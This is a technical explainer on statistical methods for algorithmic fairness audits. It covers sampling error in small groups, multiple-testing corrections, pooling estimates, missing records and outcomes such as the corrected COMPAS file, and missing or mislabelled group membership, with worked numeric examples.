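Audits with many groups often report one summary figure, such as the difference between the best and worst group. Chance pushes this figure upwards. With two equal groups and a random sample of 1,000, N's rate is as likely to be above M's as below it, so the signed gap averages zero. An auditor who reports only the size of the gap will report 5.3 points on average.

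The gap that chance produces between the highest and lowest measured accuracy grows with the number of groups. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups, and the audit data contain 50 people from each. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.16/50), or 5.7 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 100 measured accuracies will be about 93% and the lowest about 65%, a gap of about 28 points even though the true gap is zero.

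The impact ratio has the same weakness. If a small group and a large group both have a true selection rate of 44%, the rate in a sample of 50 people from the small group will fall below the common threshold of four-fifths of the large group's rate about one time in ten. With ten such small groups, the chance that at least one falls below the threshold is about 65%.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six summaries, including the best-to-worst difference and ratio, the average distance from the mean, and the variance between groups. For summaries that use absolute distances, they proved the upward statistical bias with Jensen's inequality. If Y is a group's measured rate minus the average over groups, then

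E|Y| ≥ |E(Y)|

The left side is the distance an auditor will report on average, and the right side is the true distance. They differ because positive and negative errors can cancel in E(Y), but not after the auditor removes the signs. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, all six summaries overstated the true differences.

Sampling error also distorts comparisons between attributes. Suppose the system is 80% accurate for everyone, and the auditor divides 5,000 people evenly, first into 15 age groups and then into 40 language groups. By chance alone, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracy is about 8 points for age and 15 for language, so the system would appear to have a worse problem with language.

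### Correcting the variance between groups

For the variance, Lum and colleagues could calculate the size of the error exactly. If there are K groups and σₖ is the standard error of group k's rate, then

expected measured variance = true variance + average of the σₖ²

To correct for this, the auditor estimates each σₖ² as Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ, where Yₖ is now the group's measured rate and nₖ is its size, and subtracts the average of these estimates from the measured variance between groups. If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero. In the example with 100 groups, the measured variance averages 0.0032, all of it from chance, and the correction brings it close to zero. William Cochran introduced the method in 1954, and researchers use it to measure how much results differ between studies.

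An auditor also needs an interval around the corrected figure, and the obvious way to get one is the bootstrap: resample people within each group, recalculate, and take the middle 95% of the results. This fails because the measured rates already contain sampling error and resampling adds a second helping. If μ is the group's true rate, a resampled rate has a variance of

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

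which is almost twice the original sampling variance. Subtracting the ordinary correction from each bootstrap result removes only one of the two helpings. With 100 groups of 50, this leaves a variance of about 0.003, as if the groups' true rates had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. The double-corrected estimator subtracts the larger quantity, with the resampled rate in place of μ.

Lum and colleagues tested the three versions on 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and accuracy either was 80% in every group or ranged from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance in 1,000 runs.

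| Groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The double-corrected intervals probably cover the true variance more than 95% of the time in the first two rows because that variance is zero. The estimator cannot go below zero, so an interval can miss the true value only by lying entirely above it.

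They then audited a model that predicts high income from the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records. They kept 30% of the 48,842 people for testing and compared 5 racial groups and 8 age groups. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. Without the correction, the intervals for the variance in true positive rates excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested significant disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

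The uncorrected result was weak evidence of real variation between groups. Measured variance is above zero whenever any two groups have different rates, so an uncorrected interval will almost always exclude zero. After correction, the data are still consistent with some real variation, so the corrected result does not show that the model treats the groups equally.

The formula corrects the variance but not the difference between the best and worst groups. An auditor who wants to report that difference can shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate the difference each time to see how large it gets by chance.

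### Intervals for very small groups

The usual formula for the margin is unreliable for groups of only a few people. If the algorithm approves all five eligible members of a subgroup, the estimated variance is 1 × 0/5 = 0, and the formula gives a margin of zero around 100%. An exact interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, runs from 48% to 100%. A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which rates are plausible. If the prior treats all approval rates as equally likely, the interval runs from 54% to almost 100%.

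*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in the Adult data, a group of two girls under 18 in the racial category "Other". Their selection rate was about 20 points below everyone else's. The usual formula gave a 95% interval of −20.4 to −19.2 points for the gap. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because resampling two people with the same prediction always reproduces that prediction. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points.

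That interval shows how little can be learned from the two records, but its position also depends on the prior. When the researchers based the prior on the training data instead, the upper end fell from 48.8 points to between 0 and 4, depending on how much weight they gave it. With 1,522 people in the group, all the methods produced nearly the same result.

Ferrara and colleagues combined the two approaches in a size-adaptive test of selection rates. The auditor counts the people selected and rejected, inside and outside the subgroup. If all four counts are at least 30, the test uses the standard formula. Otherwise, it uses the Bayesian interval. Over 20 random splits of the Adult data, the adaptive test found 1,097 violations in total. Using the standard formula for nearly every group raised the total to 1,159.

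The researchers compared their size-adaptive test with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 10 points. In the COMPAS data, the fixed rule flagged one small group in about half of the splits, depending on which people were in the test data, while the size-adaptive test never flagged it. In the Adult data, the fixed rule missed a smaller gap in a group large enough for the size-adaptive test to detect it. In very large groups, a significance test will flag gaps too small to matter, so the auditor still has to look at the size of the gap.

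Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. If a system rejects 90% of people overall, the size-adaptive test cannot detect a disadvantage in a subgroup with fewer than 35 members, even if the system rejects them all. If the system rejects half of all people, the test can detect a disadvantage in a group of ten only if the system rejects at least nine of them.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns this test into a score. The "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. With all 10,000 benefit applicants, a measured gap of 10 points has a margin of 4.7 points, so its excess is 5.3. In the random sample of 1,000, the same gap has a margin of 14.8, so its excess is zero. The paper averages this score over all subgroups and warns that a real gap in a small subgroup can go undetected. The average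 can therefore be low simply because the subgroups are small. In the training half of the paper's German credit data, for instance, subgroups averaged only 11 people with a positive outcome, and almost no gap in true positive rates was significant.

### Testing many subgroups at once

Intersectional groups combine several attributes, such as older women in N. Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. An audit of 10,000 people would average fewer than four people per group.

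Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 58 subgroups of a perfectly fair system at the 5% level, about three will look significant. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 95% if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A gap then has to be 3.33 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to count as significant. Detecting the 10-point gap in the benefit example then takes about 645 eligible people per group instead of 290.

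Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds that hold for all subgroups at once. They resample the whole file many times, scale each subgroup's error for its size, and record the largest scaled error each time. The 95th percentile of these largest errors determines the margins. This method accounts for overlap between subgroups such as women in N and older women in N, whose errors tend to rise and fall together because the subgroups share members.

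In the simplest version of the method, a group one-tenth the size of another gets a margin 100 times as wide, whereas ordinary sampling error would make it only about three times as wide. Cherian and Candès changed how margins scale with group size to bring them close to the ordinary pattern for groups above a chosen size, 1% of the data in their example. This made the margins slightly wider for the largest groups, and groups below the cutoff still get very wide ones.

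They offer a less strict guarantee for an auditor who only wants to know where to look next. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. They applied it, with a 10% limit, to COMPAS scores for 6,781 people in 58 subgroups defined by race, gender and age, flagging subgroups whose false positive rates appeared to be more than 5 points above average. They accept some false flags because these do less harm than wrongly certifying that a group is safe.

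### Borrowing information from related groups

Pooling makes estimates for small groups steadier by using data from similar people. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) show how small these groups can be, using hospital records of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Of the 32 subgroups by gender, age and race or ethnicity, 8 had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

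The method fits a regression to all the subgroups' measured rates, so the estimate for older Hispanic women, for example, draws on data from other women, other older patients and other Hispanic patients. The model also has a term for each specific combination, so it can reproduce a subgroup's own rate if the data support it. A penalty on large coefficients keeps the model from fitting chance differences. In tests on two real datasets and several partly simulated ones, the method was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups.

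Pooled estimates are more precise but somewhat biased, and that bias can hide a problem that affects only one combination. Suppose the algorithm approves 5 of 10 eligible older women in N, while the pattern in related groups predicts 75%. If subgroups typically differ from the pattern by about 5 points, a simple pooling formula gives the women's own data a weight of about 11% and estimates their approval rate at 72%. That estimate is reasonable if their low rate was due to chance, but it hides the problem if the algorithm really does approve only half of them. Auditors who pool should therefore show the raw counts beside the pooled estimate.

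### Whether to leave small groups out

Auditors often drop small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". This removes much of the noise that inflates the summaries above. However, dropping small groups can exclude the people an audit is most likely to overlook, and Lum and colleagues warn that it may marginalise these groups further. A merged category can average a badly treated group with a well treated one.

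New York's hiring rule allows an auditor to leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives its size and selection rate. A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small, because 2% of 100,000 applicants is 2,000 people, which is plenty for a useful estimate, while 2% of 1,000 is only 20.

Another proposal, by Michael Kearns and colleagues, is to keep small groups but multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007, which passes a limit of 0.01. If it makes up 20%, the weighted gap is 0.14, which fails. With that limit, a group below 1% of the data has no protection, and an organisation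 can improve its result by collecting less data about a group.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose setting the same minimum performance for every group and deciding openly who has the burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes that the system meets the minimum until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" presumes that it does not. If the system approves 28 of 40 eligible members of a subgroup, or 70%, the optimist would accept that it meets any minimum up to about 82%, because the data cannot rule out a true rate that high. The pessimist would accept this only for a minimum below about 58%. With 280 approvals out of 400, these limits would be 74% and 66%.

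The optimist's rule gives an organisation a reason to keep its audit data small, as Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge. For a finished system, more audit data would only narrow the interval, so the optimist's figure would usually fall. In their tests on 18 benchmark datasets, the figure generally rose as the data grew, but they also trained the models on the growing data, and the models improved. The tests therefore don't show that the incentive is harmless for a finished system.

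The same asymmetry makes "no significant gap" a misleading result in a small audit. The random sample of 1,000 benefit applicants would miss a true 10-point gap about three times out of four, so an auditor who then reported parity would be making a favorable assumption without saying so. In *KAISEN*'s synthetic audits, the number of significant results for an attribute tracked the ratio of the gap to the smallest detectable gap more closely than it tracked the size of the gap itself.

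To support a claim of parity, the auditor has to choose a tolerance and show that the gap lies within it. The standard equivalence test requires the entire 90% confidence interval for the gap to fall within that tolerance. If the algorithm really approves 80% of eligible people in both groups, showing that the gap is smaller than 5 points with 80% power takes about 1,100 eligible people from each group. The agency's full file has only 400 eligible people from N, so an audit of all 10,000 applicants would still have only about a 50% chance of showing this.

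## Handling missing records, feature values and outcomes

A margin of error accounts for random variation, but not for people being systematically missing from the audit data. Before calculating any rates, an auditor should find out who is missing and why.

### Checking the file against the population

The first check is to compare the number of records in the audit file with the number of applications from each group. Suppose the benefit agency's published statistics list 10,000 applications, 1,000 from group N and the rest from group M, but the audit file has 9,600 records, 700 of them from N. The file is then missing 30% of N's applications and about 1% of M's. Repeating the comparison by month, office and decision helps to show where records were lost.

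The next check is to tabulate missing values by group and by decision. Suppose the file is complete, but the agency has established true eligibility for only some applicants. It followed up everyone it approved, half of those it refused in group M and a quarter of those it refused in group N.

| Outcome known for | M | N |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants | 3,960 of 3,960 | 440 of 440 |
| Refused applicants | 2,520 of 5,040 | 140 of 560 |
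| Everyone | 72% | 58% |

The rows above the last one show that every missing outcome belongs to a refused applicant. This matters much more for the error rates than the moderate difference between the groups that the last row alone would suggest.

The auditor should then list every rule that removed people from the file and count the people each rule removed, broken down by group, decision and outcome.

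### The error in ProPublica's COMPAS file

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) traced the exclusions in the file ProPublica used to study reoffending within two years. ProPublica began with 11,757 people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, whom officials had scored in 2013 and 2014. It dropped the people with the last 756 ID numbers for no known reason, and another 670 because it could not find their case records.

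ProPublica then tried to limit the file to people it had observed for two years. Its arrest records ended around 1 April 2016, so it should have removed everyone scored after 1 April 2014. Instead, it removed those people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had, which left 998 extra reoffenders in a file of 7,214 people. Barenstein found the mistake by plotting the number of people by screening date and seeing that the file contained only reoffenders after the cutoff.

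| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value, Black and white defendants | 63% and 59% | 55% and 49% |
| Share of low-scored people who did not reoffend | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False positive rate, Black and white defendants | 44.8% and 23.5% | 44.8% and 23.5% |
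| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The false positive rate did not change because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the mistake affected none of them. The false negative rate hardly changed because 62% of the extra reoffenders had a medium or high score, compared with 63% of the other reoffenders. ProPublica's best-known finding, the higher false positive rate for Black defendants, therefore still holds after the correction. The correction did change the statistics that Northpointe, the score's developer, used to defend it, and the racial gap in positive predictive value grew from about 4 percentage points to about 6.

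Northpointe worked from the same file and did not notice the mistake. Researchers still use the uncorrected version. For example, *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2025) reports experiments on all 7,214 records.

The pattern in the table holds generally. True and false positive rates are calculated among people with the same true outcome, so excluding records does not bias them if exclusion depends only on that outcome within each group. Positive predictive value is calculated among people who received the same decision, so excluding records does not bias it if exclusion depends only on the decision. *When Listwise Deletion Works* (2026) similarly argues that in regression, whether an analyst can safely drop incomplete rows depends on what caused the gaps, and that the usual label, such as "missing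 at random", is not enough to tell.

### Which groups have more missing data

*Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making* (Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, 2024) examined errors in five public datasets: two from the US census, two on credit and one on heart disease. It compared privileged and disadvantaged groups defined by sex, race or age. Missing values were more common in the disadvantaged group in four of six comparisons, and in two of three comparisons of intersectional groups. In the 2023 conference version, the groups had different rates of missing values in 17 columns, and the disadvantaged group had the higher rate in 14 of them.

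They found no such pattern for outliers or wrong labels. In most comparisons, the software even flagged more suspected label errors in the privileged group. This is weak evidence that those errors are spread evenly, because missing values are easy to identify but software can only estimate which values are wrong, and the researchers had no correct version of the data to check the results against. Some detectors flagged up to 51% of a group's records. Guha and colleagues suggest that the detectors may mainly catch the kinds of errors that affect the majority group.

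### Missing values that look like zeros

Some missing values don't appear as blank cells. A public agency may have detailed medical records for people with public insurance and none for people with private insurance. Someone who paid privately for ten therapy sessions is then recorded as having had 0, the same as someone who had no therapy.

*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) models under-reporting by multiplying each true value by an unseen 1 or 0, where the chance of a 0 depends on the group. Standard methods for missing data fail here because they need to know which values are missing. Dropping everyone with a recorded zero also removes people whose true count is zero, and imputing a higher number records treatment those people never had. In tests on real data, under-reporting usually widened the gap in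 selection rates between groups, although in theory it can also narrow it.

The algorithm receives the same false zeros, so they affect its decisions and therefore the true gap. An auditor who has the recorded decisions can still measure that gap correctly. But the audit will be wrong if it treats people with equal recorded counts as equally ill, or uses the counts to estimate missing outcomes. To look for false zeros, the auditor can compare the share of zeros between groups and between types of insurance, and check a sample of zeros against another source.

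For ordinary blanks, the auditor also needs to know when the value went missing. If the income box was already empty when the agency made its decision, an auditor who reruns the algorithm should leave it empty and apply the agency's usual procedure for blanks, because filling it in would test a decision the applicant never received. If the agency had the income but removed it from the audit copy, the auditor needs the value or the original decision.

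### Outcomes known mainly for one decision

The decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases that defendant, and a bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it lends the money. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The benefit agency has a milder version, since it followed up some of the people it refused. Take the first version of the example, in which the algorithm approves 80% of eligible applicants in both groups. The agency knows of 360 eligible people among those it refused in M and 20 in N. If the auditor uses only applicants with a known outcome, the true positive rates are

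M: 2,880 / (2,880 + 360) = 88.9%

N: 320 / (320 + 20) = 94.1%

Both are too high, and N appears to be 5 points better off. The false positive rates, which are really 20%, become 33.3% for M and 50% for N. The positive predictive value is still correct at 72.7% for both groups, because follow-up depended only on the decision.

More data would not help, because this is statistical bias and not sampling error. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, prove this for files that contain only people who received one decision in the past. Let Ŷ be the algorithm's prediction, Y the true outcome, G the group, and D = 1 if the person is in the file. The auditor wants

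P(Ŷ | Y, G)

but the file gives

P(Ŷ | Y, G, D = 1)

A group's error rates in the file match those in the full population only if, among members of the group with the same outcome, the prediction is unrelated to whether a person is in the file. That is unlikely when the earlier decision-maker and the algorithm rely on the same features. If a bank lent only to people with high incomes, its file will mostly contain people whom a new income-based score also favours. The group error rates estimated from such a file are therefore inconsistent, meaning that they converge to the wrong values as the file grows.

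Selection rates need no outcome labels, so missing outcomes don't distort them as long as refused applicants are still in the file. Goel and colleagues show that when whole records are missing, selection rates are wrong too. The widely used German credit dataset has this problem because it covers only people who received loans.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that exist but are hidden and outcomes that exist only for accepted people. For example, someone refused a benefit was either eligible or not, and an investigator can find out later. But someone refused a loan never had one to repay, so the auditor has to estimate whether they would have repaid it, and no investigation can check the estimate.

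### Five ways to handle the missing outcomes

The table applies five methods to the same follow-up data. The true rate is 80% in both groups.

| Method | True positive rate, M | True positive rate, N | What has to be true | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop people with no known outcome | 88.9% | 94.1% | Within each group, being followed up depends only on true eligibility | Follow-up differs between approved and refused people |
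| Impute outcomes at the rate found among refused people in the same group | 80% | 80% | Refused people without follow-up resemble those with it | Results change with the imputation model |
| Weight by the inverse of the follow-up rate | 80% | 80% | The same, and every kind of applicant has some follow-up | Very large weights, or weighted totals that do not match known totals |
| Worst-case bounds | 50% to 88.9% | 42.1% to 94.1% | The known outcomes are correct | A range too wide to show which group is worse off |
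| Investigate 280 randomly chosen refusals per group | 80% ± 4.5 | 80% ± 3.2 | The choice is random and investigators resolve nearly every case | Many unresolved cases, especially in one group |

#### Dropping incomplete records

Dropping incomplete records is the most common way to handle missing data. Bhatti and colleagues cite a review of research in several disciplines in which 81% of studies used this method. Many statistics programs also do this by default, so an auditor may drop records without meaning to.

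Comparing the dropped rows with the rest can be misleading. In an experiment discussed by Bhatti and colleagues, Fernando and colleagues (2021) found smaller gaps in selection rates among incomplete rows and concluded that those rows were fairer. The gaps may have been smaller only because selection rates were low in both groups. Rates of 4% and 2% differ by 2 percentage points and rates of 40% and 20% differ by 20, but in both cases one group is half as likely to be selected as the other.

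Some auditors run the analysis with and without incomplete records. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its software for reviewing requests for medical treatment, did this for adjusted gaps in error rates, where some records lacked demographic details. The results by sex, age and socioeconomic status stayed much the same, while the intervals for race and ethnicity widened because fewer records remained. The company took this as evidence that its conclusions were robust. Such agreement provides only limited reassurance, because any error caused by people missing from the file altogether would affect both analyses.

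#### Imputation

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate. The simplest kind uses the most common value, which works badly here. Only one in seven of the refused applicants with a known outcome was eligible, so this rule would mark every refused applicant with a missing outcome as ineligible. The true positive rates would still be 88.9% and 94.1%, the same as if the auditor had dropped those people.

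The auditor should instead preserve the proportion by counting one in seven of the 420 refused people in N without follow-up as eligible. That adds 60 people and gives 320 / (320 + 20 + 60) = 80%. In practice the auditor would predict each person's chance of being eligible from income, household size and other features.

If the agency had followed up only the people it approved, the auditor would have to use their outcomes to predict whether refused people were eligible. Without features to distinguish people, the auditor would assign everyone the approved group's eligibility rate of 72.7%, and both estimated true positive rates would equal the selection rate of 44%. Features help if they explain the earlier decisions. Goel and colleagues show that the auditor can recover the link between features and outcomes when a fully automated system made those decisions from recorded features. The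 auditor still has to extrapolate if the system refused everyone with certain features. When people made the decisions, the auditor may not be able to recover the link. For example, a judge can see whether a defendant's family has come to court, which may affect both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour but is not in the file.

A single imputed file also looks more certain than it should, because the software treats guesses as facts. Multiple imputation creates several completed files, each with different random draws, and calculates the gap in each. If there are *m* files, the usual formula for the variance of the average gap is

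T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where W is the average sampling variance within a file and B is the variance of the gap between files. Bhatti and colleagues write that no method yet exists for combining fairness measures in this way. That seems too pessimistic for a simple difference between two rates, where this formula should work well enough in reasonably large groups. It is less suitable for the absolute size of a gap or for the largest gap among many groups, both of which chance pushes upwards.

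Recent experiments on imputation are more informative about training than about auditing. Bhatti and colleagues removed feature values from three datasets at a rate of 50%, repaired the training data in four ways and trained four types of model. On average, dropping incomplete rows gave the smallest gaps, and imputing the most common value or a value from similar records gave the largest, though a smaller gap is not necessarily more accurate. The reason for the missing values made little difference. But the researchers scored every model on complete test data with complete outcomes, so their results do not show that an auditor can ignore why outcomes are missing.

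In a study of more than 26,000 models, Guha and colleagues imputed missing values in both the training and the test data. The gap in true positive rates between groups defined by a single attribute was larger than in models trained only on complete rows in 37% of cases, and smaller in 14.8%. For intersectional groups, the gap was larger in 22.2% of cases and smaller in 27.8%. No method seems to be reliably best. Akpinar and colleagues report that Jeanselme and colleagues reached the same conclusion for medical records in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022). An auditor who imputes should therefore try several methods and publish all the results.

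#### Inverse-probability weighting

Weighting uses only the people whose outcomes are known, but lets each of them represent similar people whose outcomes are unknown. The agency followed up half of the people refused in M, so each person followed up counts as 1 / 0.5 = 2. It followed up a quarter of those refused in N, so each counts as 1 / 0.25 = 4. Approved people each count once.

M: 2,880 / (2,880 + 2 × 360) = 80%

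N: 320 / (320 + 4 × 20) = 80%

The false positive rates also return to 20%. The correction reduces precision, because N's result now depends on 20 eligible people who each count four times. Even though the file covers all 10,000 applicants, the random choice of whom to follow up gives the gap a margin of error of about 5.7 points.

In real data the auditor usually has to estimate the follow-up rate from people's features. Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, studied how well this works when the audit uses only complete records. They measured the gap between two groups' average prediction errors and gave each record a weight proportional to 1/π, where π is the probability that a record like it is complete. They proved an upper limit on the error in the measured gap, which has two parts:

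error ≤ mismatch between the weighted records and the population + sampling term

The sampling term shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), where *n* is the number of complete records in the smaller group, so for a fixed total number of records it grows as the groups become more unequal in size. More data does not shrink the mismatch, but correct weights eliminate it. Equal weights are correct only when values are missing completely at random. If the auditor's model of the missing data is wrong, weighting can increase the mismatch.

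A wrong model may leave no trace. Suppose that eligible people whom the agency refused in N are less likely to answer its letters. The agency still follows up 140 people there, but only 10 of them are eligible instead of 20. The overall follow-up rate is still 25%, so the auditor uses the same weight of 4 and gets

320 / (320 + 4 × 10) = 88.9%

N now appears almost 9 points better off than M. The auditor can check whether the weighted records match all refused applicants in age, income and application date. A mismatch would show that the weights are wrong. Even if they match, the two groups could still differ in eligibility in a way that none of those features captures.

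Weighting is impossible for a type of applicant with no follow-up, because the weight is one divided by the probability of follow-up, which is zero. This is usual in lending and bail, where the people refused have no observed outcome.

#### Worst-case bounds

An auditor can calculate the most extreme possibilities without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. N's true positive rate would be 320 / 760, or 42.1%, if all 420 refused people in N without follow-up were eligible, and 94.1% if none were. M's range is 50% to 88.9%, so N's rate could be up to 47 points lower than M's or up to 44 points higher.

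Bounds become useful when few outcomes are missing. If the agency had followed up 95% of its refusals in both groups, each rate would lie between 75.5% and 80.8%, and the gap could not exceed 5.3 points in either direction.

A moderate assumption can also narrow the bounds. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) limit how much the chance of the outcome can differ between people whose outcomes are known and people with the same recorded features whose outcomes are missing. They applied this to a credit score and personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Among applicants who received loans, the score's mean squared error was 24.2% larger for people with below-median incomes. This gap could disappear across all applicants only if those without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default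 as similar applicants with loans. The gap also depended on the measure, since the score was about equally good at ranking defaulters above other borrowers in both income groups.

An audit can sometimes show that a better algorithm exists even when the bounds on the gap are wide. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, compare an existing yes-or-no algorithm with all the alternatives that could use the same inputs, measuring fairness by the difference in selection rates. In some cases they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. That could matter in US employment law, under which a practice with unequal effects can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

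#### Outcomes for a random sample of refused cases

The most reliable solution is to collect some of the missing outcomes. The benefit agency could pick 280 refused applicants at random from each group and investigate whether they were eligible. These 560 investigations would give a margin of error of about 5.5 points for the gap. This is no more precise than weighting the agency's existing follow-up, but it doesn't require assuming that the people who answered letters resemble those who did not.

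A bank could in principle lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, at the cost of some bad loans. A court cannot release defendants at random for an audit, but the way judges are assigned may already provide something close to an experiment. In New York City, bail judges are assigned to cases nearly at random, and some release many more defendants than others. Suppose 20% of released defendants commit misconduct under judges who release 70% of defendants, and 24% do under judges who release 85%. A straight line through these points gives an estimated misconduct rate of 28% for a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, including the defendants who were actually detained.

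*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used this method to audit an algorithm that recommends which defendants to release. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), by the same researchers, applied the idea to risk scores and found that a conventional algorithm scored Black defendants 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The method needs judges whose release rates come close to 100%, because the result depends more on the line's shape the further the auditor has to extend it.

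A random sample can have missing data of its own. If investigators cannot resolve 28 of the 280 cases from N, and typically find 36 eligible people among the rest, the worst-case range for N's true positive rate is 71.4% to 81.6%, before accounting for sampling error. Investigating a smaller sample thoroughly is therefore usually better than sending letters to a large one and using whatever replies come back.

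## Handling missing or inferred group membership

An auditor who has every decision and outcome still cannot compare M with N without knowing who belongs to which group. Some files have no group labels, and others have labels that are incomplete, wrong or late.

### Why group labels are missing

Some organisations lack group labels because the law restricts what they may ask. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for credit cards or car loans about their race, although mortgage lenders do record it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) mentions an exception for voluntary answers that a lender collects only to check its compliance with the law. It also reports that US health plans could ask new members, but not existing ones, about their race and ethnicity.

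Other organisations ask people for their race, but few people answer. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) notes that health plans and hospitals lack race data for most of their members and patients, because collecting it is expensive and people fear that their answers will lead to discrimination.

### Asking people or linking records

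*Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024), a guide for organisations that test AI systems, describes several ways to handle missing group labels. The auditor can ask people for their group membership, link the file to another dataset that has the labels, or infer the labels from other information. The auditor can also compare places instead of people, for example mostly white postcodes with mostly Black ones, but this does not show how the system treats Black people as such.

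People's own answers are the standard by which researchers judge the other methods, but the timing of the question matters. Suppose the benefit agency encloses its question about group membership with the decision letter. In the second version of the example, where the true gap is 10 points, half of the 120 eligible people refused in N ignore the question, as do a tenth of the 280 approved. If the auditor drops everyone without an answer, N's true positive rate becomes

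252 / (252 + 60) = 80.8%

If answers from M do not depend on the decision, M's rate stays at 80% and the gap disappears. Asking on the application form would prevent the decision from affecting people's answers, but those who decline may still differ from those who answer.

Linking records requires an identifier that appears in both datasets, such as a tax number. Linking adds group labels only for people in both datasets, so the auditor should check whether the system approves matched and unmatched people at similar rates.

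### Labels that arrive late

Group membership can also be missing because the audit took place before it was recorded. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) measured this delay in the records of 5.3 million adult patients from more than 1,000 US primary care practices. Every change to a record had a date, so the researchers could see when each patient's race first appeared. For 73% of patients, it appeared later than it could have, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days.

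The researchers then reconstructed what an analyst would have found at different times. For 1.8 million patients from the first quarter of 2018, they calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group. Right after the quarter ended, only 59% of these patients had a recorded race. The researchers repeated the calculation as more labels arrived, keeping the health data fixed so that any change in the results came from the labels.

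The early figures were mostly too low because patients whose labels arrived late were older and less healthy. For example, the early figure for the share of Hispanic patients who had taken a common diabetes test was 5.6 percentage points too low. For that test, the average error was 4.8 points for a single group's share but 1.3 points for the gap between two groups, because the errors were mostly in the same direction and partly cancelled out.

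The errors were larger in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients was almost zero in the early data but more than 5 points in the later data. At individual practices, 13% of the early estimates were off by more than 10 points.

These results probably understate the problem, since the study left out about 900,000 patients whose race was never recorded in a usable form. The dates show when information reached the research database, which may be later than when the patient gave it to the practice, but an outside auditor would face the same delay. It therefore helps to record the date of the data extract and repeat the calculation once more labels have arrived.

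### Wrong labels and the measured gap

Labels that are present may still be wrong. In the second version of the benefit example, suppose the agency records 5% of M as N and 20% of N as M, regardless of eligibility or decision. Among eligible people, the file then shows:

| | Really M | Really N | Total | Approved | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as M | 3,420 | 80 | 3,500 | 2,792 | 79.8% |
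| Recorded as N | 180 | 320 | 500 | 368 | 73.6% |

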